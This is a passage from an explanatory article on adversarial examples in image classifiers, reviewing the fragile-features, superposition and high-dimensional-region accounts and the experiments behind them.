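People usually withstand the changes that fool ordinary networks, with known exceptions under certain conditions. In work that Bartoldson and colleagues review, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) misled people with changes computed against ordinary networks, but only when people had limited time to look. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) used high-resolution photographs and small ℓ2 changes, and found that people were easier to mislead when the changes were computed against an adversarially trained network. Even extra time may not help people against those changes. Veerabadran and colleagues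 (2023) found a subtler bias. When people were asked which of two slightly altered pictures looked more like a cat, for example, they chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance would predict.

These results are consistent with the idea that adversarial training makes a network rely more on the features people use. If so, fooling the network with a small perturbation requires changing features that people also notice.

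### Useful but fragile features

What do ordinary networks rely on instead? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that they use real patterns in the data that people cannot see. A feature here is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have average 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

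average of y·f(x) > 0,

so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. The faint signal of ±0.01 in the earlier example of cats and lorries is useful but not robustly so. Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature equally.

To test whether photographs contain such fragile features, they built a training set in which every useful visible feature was misleading or irrelevant:

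1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a new label at random, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat". To a person it is still a dog with the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test images |
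|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class always given the same new label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking, because if every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learned from the visible dogs would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. About nine-tenths of the labels in the random version look wrong to a person, far more than any guarantee against contamination allows, yet the network learned a good deal that applied to correctly labelled photographs.

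This also explains why changes computed for one network fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the third kind of training set. The better a design learned from it, the more often attacks on the original network also fooled ordinarily trained networks of that design.

In a further experiment, the researchers used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture until the network's internal response to it matched its response to the training image. Ordinary training on the resulting pictures produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they repeated the experiment with an ordinary network as the filter, the newly trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

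Preetum Nakkiran replied by constructing adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify real images. Such examples exploit no useful feature, so fragile features can't cause every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that networks will remain vulnerable as long as training doesn't discourage the use of fragile features. Gabriel Goh objected more narrowly that altering an image towards "cat" may also make it slightly more cat-like in a robust way. Goh found that this could explain a small part of the accuracy with random labels, but it does not explain the result with fixed new labels, where the robust features point to the wrong class.

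A more recent paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), proposes that adversarial examples arise because a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so an attacker can raise the network's "cat" response by slightly changing many features that have nothing to do with cats. In small artificial models, changing the amount of overlap changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the overlap. For ResNet-18, a real image network, Gorton and Lewis tested only the effect of adversarial training on the overlap, so the paper doesn't show whether reducing the overlap would make such a network robust.

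### The images that a network accepts as a cat

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), looks at all the images that a network would confidently assign to a class, including those that no camera would produce. For each class, they consider the region of the cube in which the network's confidence exceeds 90%. They take samples from it as follows:

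1. Start with random noise, with every value drawn evenly from 0 to 1.
2. Adjust the values in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in "cat".
3. Return any value that has left the range to 0 or 1.
4. Repeat until the confidence passes 90%.

They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along the principal components, the participation ratio is

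(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

This measure of dimension equals d if all the variances are the same and 1 if only one of them is above zero. A second method, used as a check, compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is at least 10% further away than the first for about 15% of points, while in 500 dimensions this almost never happens. With a limited number of samples, this method underestimates high dimensions, so its results for networks are lower bounds on the true dimension.

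For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class it was about 10, or about 20 by the neighbour method. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower ratios, but even the most robust had ratios of about 250. Most samples looked like noise. A few from the most robust networks were recognisable, such as deer from a region with a ratio of 80.

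The results were similar at higher resolution. An ordinary ResNet-50 for ImageNet had a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. The ratio for photographs was about 20. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, had a similarly high ratio to ResNet-50's, both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

### Does the dimension of these regions cause vulnerability?

Salvatore and colleagues argue that it does, because a region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every point. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid that has d dimensions and a random centre in a cube with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is roughly

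(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by a mean square of 1/6, so each of these D − d directions adds 1/6. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part of this distance beyond R counts.

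In their simulation with D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. These correspond to distances of about 22 and 7, both far more than the 1.74 that a budget of 8/255 allows. The model shows how a region can get closer as its dimension grows, but it doesn't explain why the region would be close enough for an attacker to reach.

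The model also requires large radii. If R is close to zero, the squared distance is about 512 for every d, because a tiny ball is far from nearly everything even if it has 3,072 dimensions. The region for any network with a continuous response has full dimension in the strict sense, because a network that is more than 90% confident about one picture is also more than 90% confident about all sufficiently similar pictures, whichever values change. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread out.

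That spread depends on where the sampling starts. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the value for the ordinary network. Salvatore and colleagues found that a very small change to noise makes such a network confidently classify it as a cat, so the network's samples are still nearly noise. Samples for a robust network have to move much further and lose more of the noise. The ratio and the distance from noise therefore partly measure the same thing, which makes their close relationship less informative. The researchers did confirm that networks whose regions are far from noise also tend to have regions far from real photographs.

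Another difficulty is that the 90% threshold is stricter for robust networks. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about photographs they classify correctly, whereas robust networks are typically 60–70% confident. Typical photographs therefore meet the threshold for an ordinary network, but an image must be more extreme than most real photographs to meet it for a robust one.

Confidence can change without any change in robustness. Networks convert a score for each label into probabilities, and with two labels, 90% confidence requires a gap of about 2.2 between the scores. Halving all the scores leaves the network's labels and robust accuracy unchanged, but an image then needs a gap of about 4.4 in the original scores to reach 90%, so the region shrinks. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold according to its typical confidence on real photographs. For ImageNet,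 the researchers lowered the threshold to 80%, which is still above the typical confidence of robust networks.

Even a perfect correlation would not show that lower ratios make networks more robust. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension of these regions, so training for robustness may have caused both the higher robust accuracy and the lower ratios. An experiment could test this by reducing the ratio without adversarial training and then attacking the network. The comparison does show that networks with the same 3,072 inputs can differ greatly in how they treat the space between photographs.

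Salvatore and colleagues also argue that fragile features cannot be the whole explanation, because robust networks don't just ignore particular features; their entire regions shrink. This objection is not decisive, since a network that ignores thousands of fragile patterns also has fewer ways to classify noise confidently.

### Directions that the data never use

Photographs vary in few directions, and training may leave a network sensitive to the rest. Suppose a linear classifier starts with random weights. Gradient descent changes them only by adding or subtracting multiples of the training images. If the images have no component in a given direction, the weights keep their random initial component in that direction, so the classifier still responds to changes along it.

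Suppose the images use only 30 of 3,072 directions, and the starting weights have an ℓ2 length of 1. About 99% of their squared length is then in unused directions. These weights have no effect on unaltered images, so the classifier can be perfectly accurate. But an attacker can shift an image in the direction of these weights, and a shift of length 1 changes the score by about 1. If typical scores are also about 1, that is enough to reach the boundary. When the shift is spread over 3,072 values, it typically changes each value by about 5 of the 255 brightness steps, and over 150,528 values, by less than one. The copied pixels described earlier are a special case, because the difference between two identical copies is an unused direction.

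*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that the problem also occurs in simple neural networks. It also shows that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, can reduce it. In Haldar and colleagues' model, described earlier, training can even make networks more sensitive to these directions.

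Adversarial training shrinks the leftover weights in directions where photographs never vary, because altered images do have components in those directions and the weights then raise the loss. This could also produce the correlation that Salvatore and colleagues found. An ordinary network can become confident by following thousands of these directions, and adversarial training would stop it from following many of them while raising robust accuracy.

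On this account, a higher input dimension matters because it adds directions that training may leave uncontrolled. These directions lead away from realistic photographs, so they cannot explain the adversarial examples that Stutz and colleagues (2019) also found within the range of realistic images.
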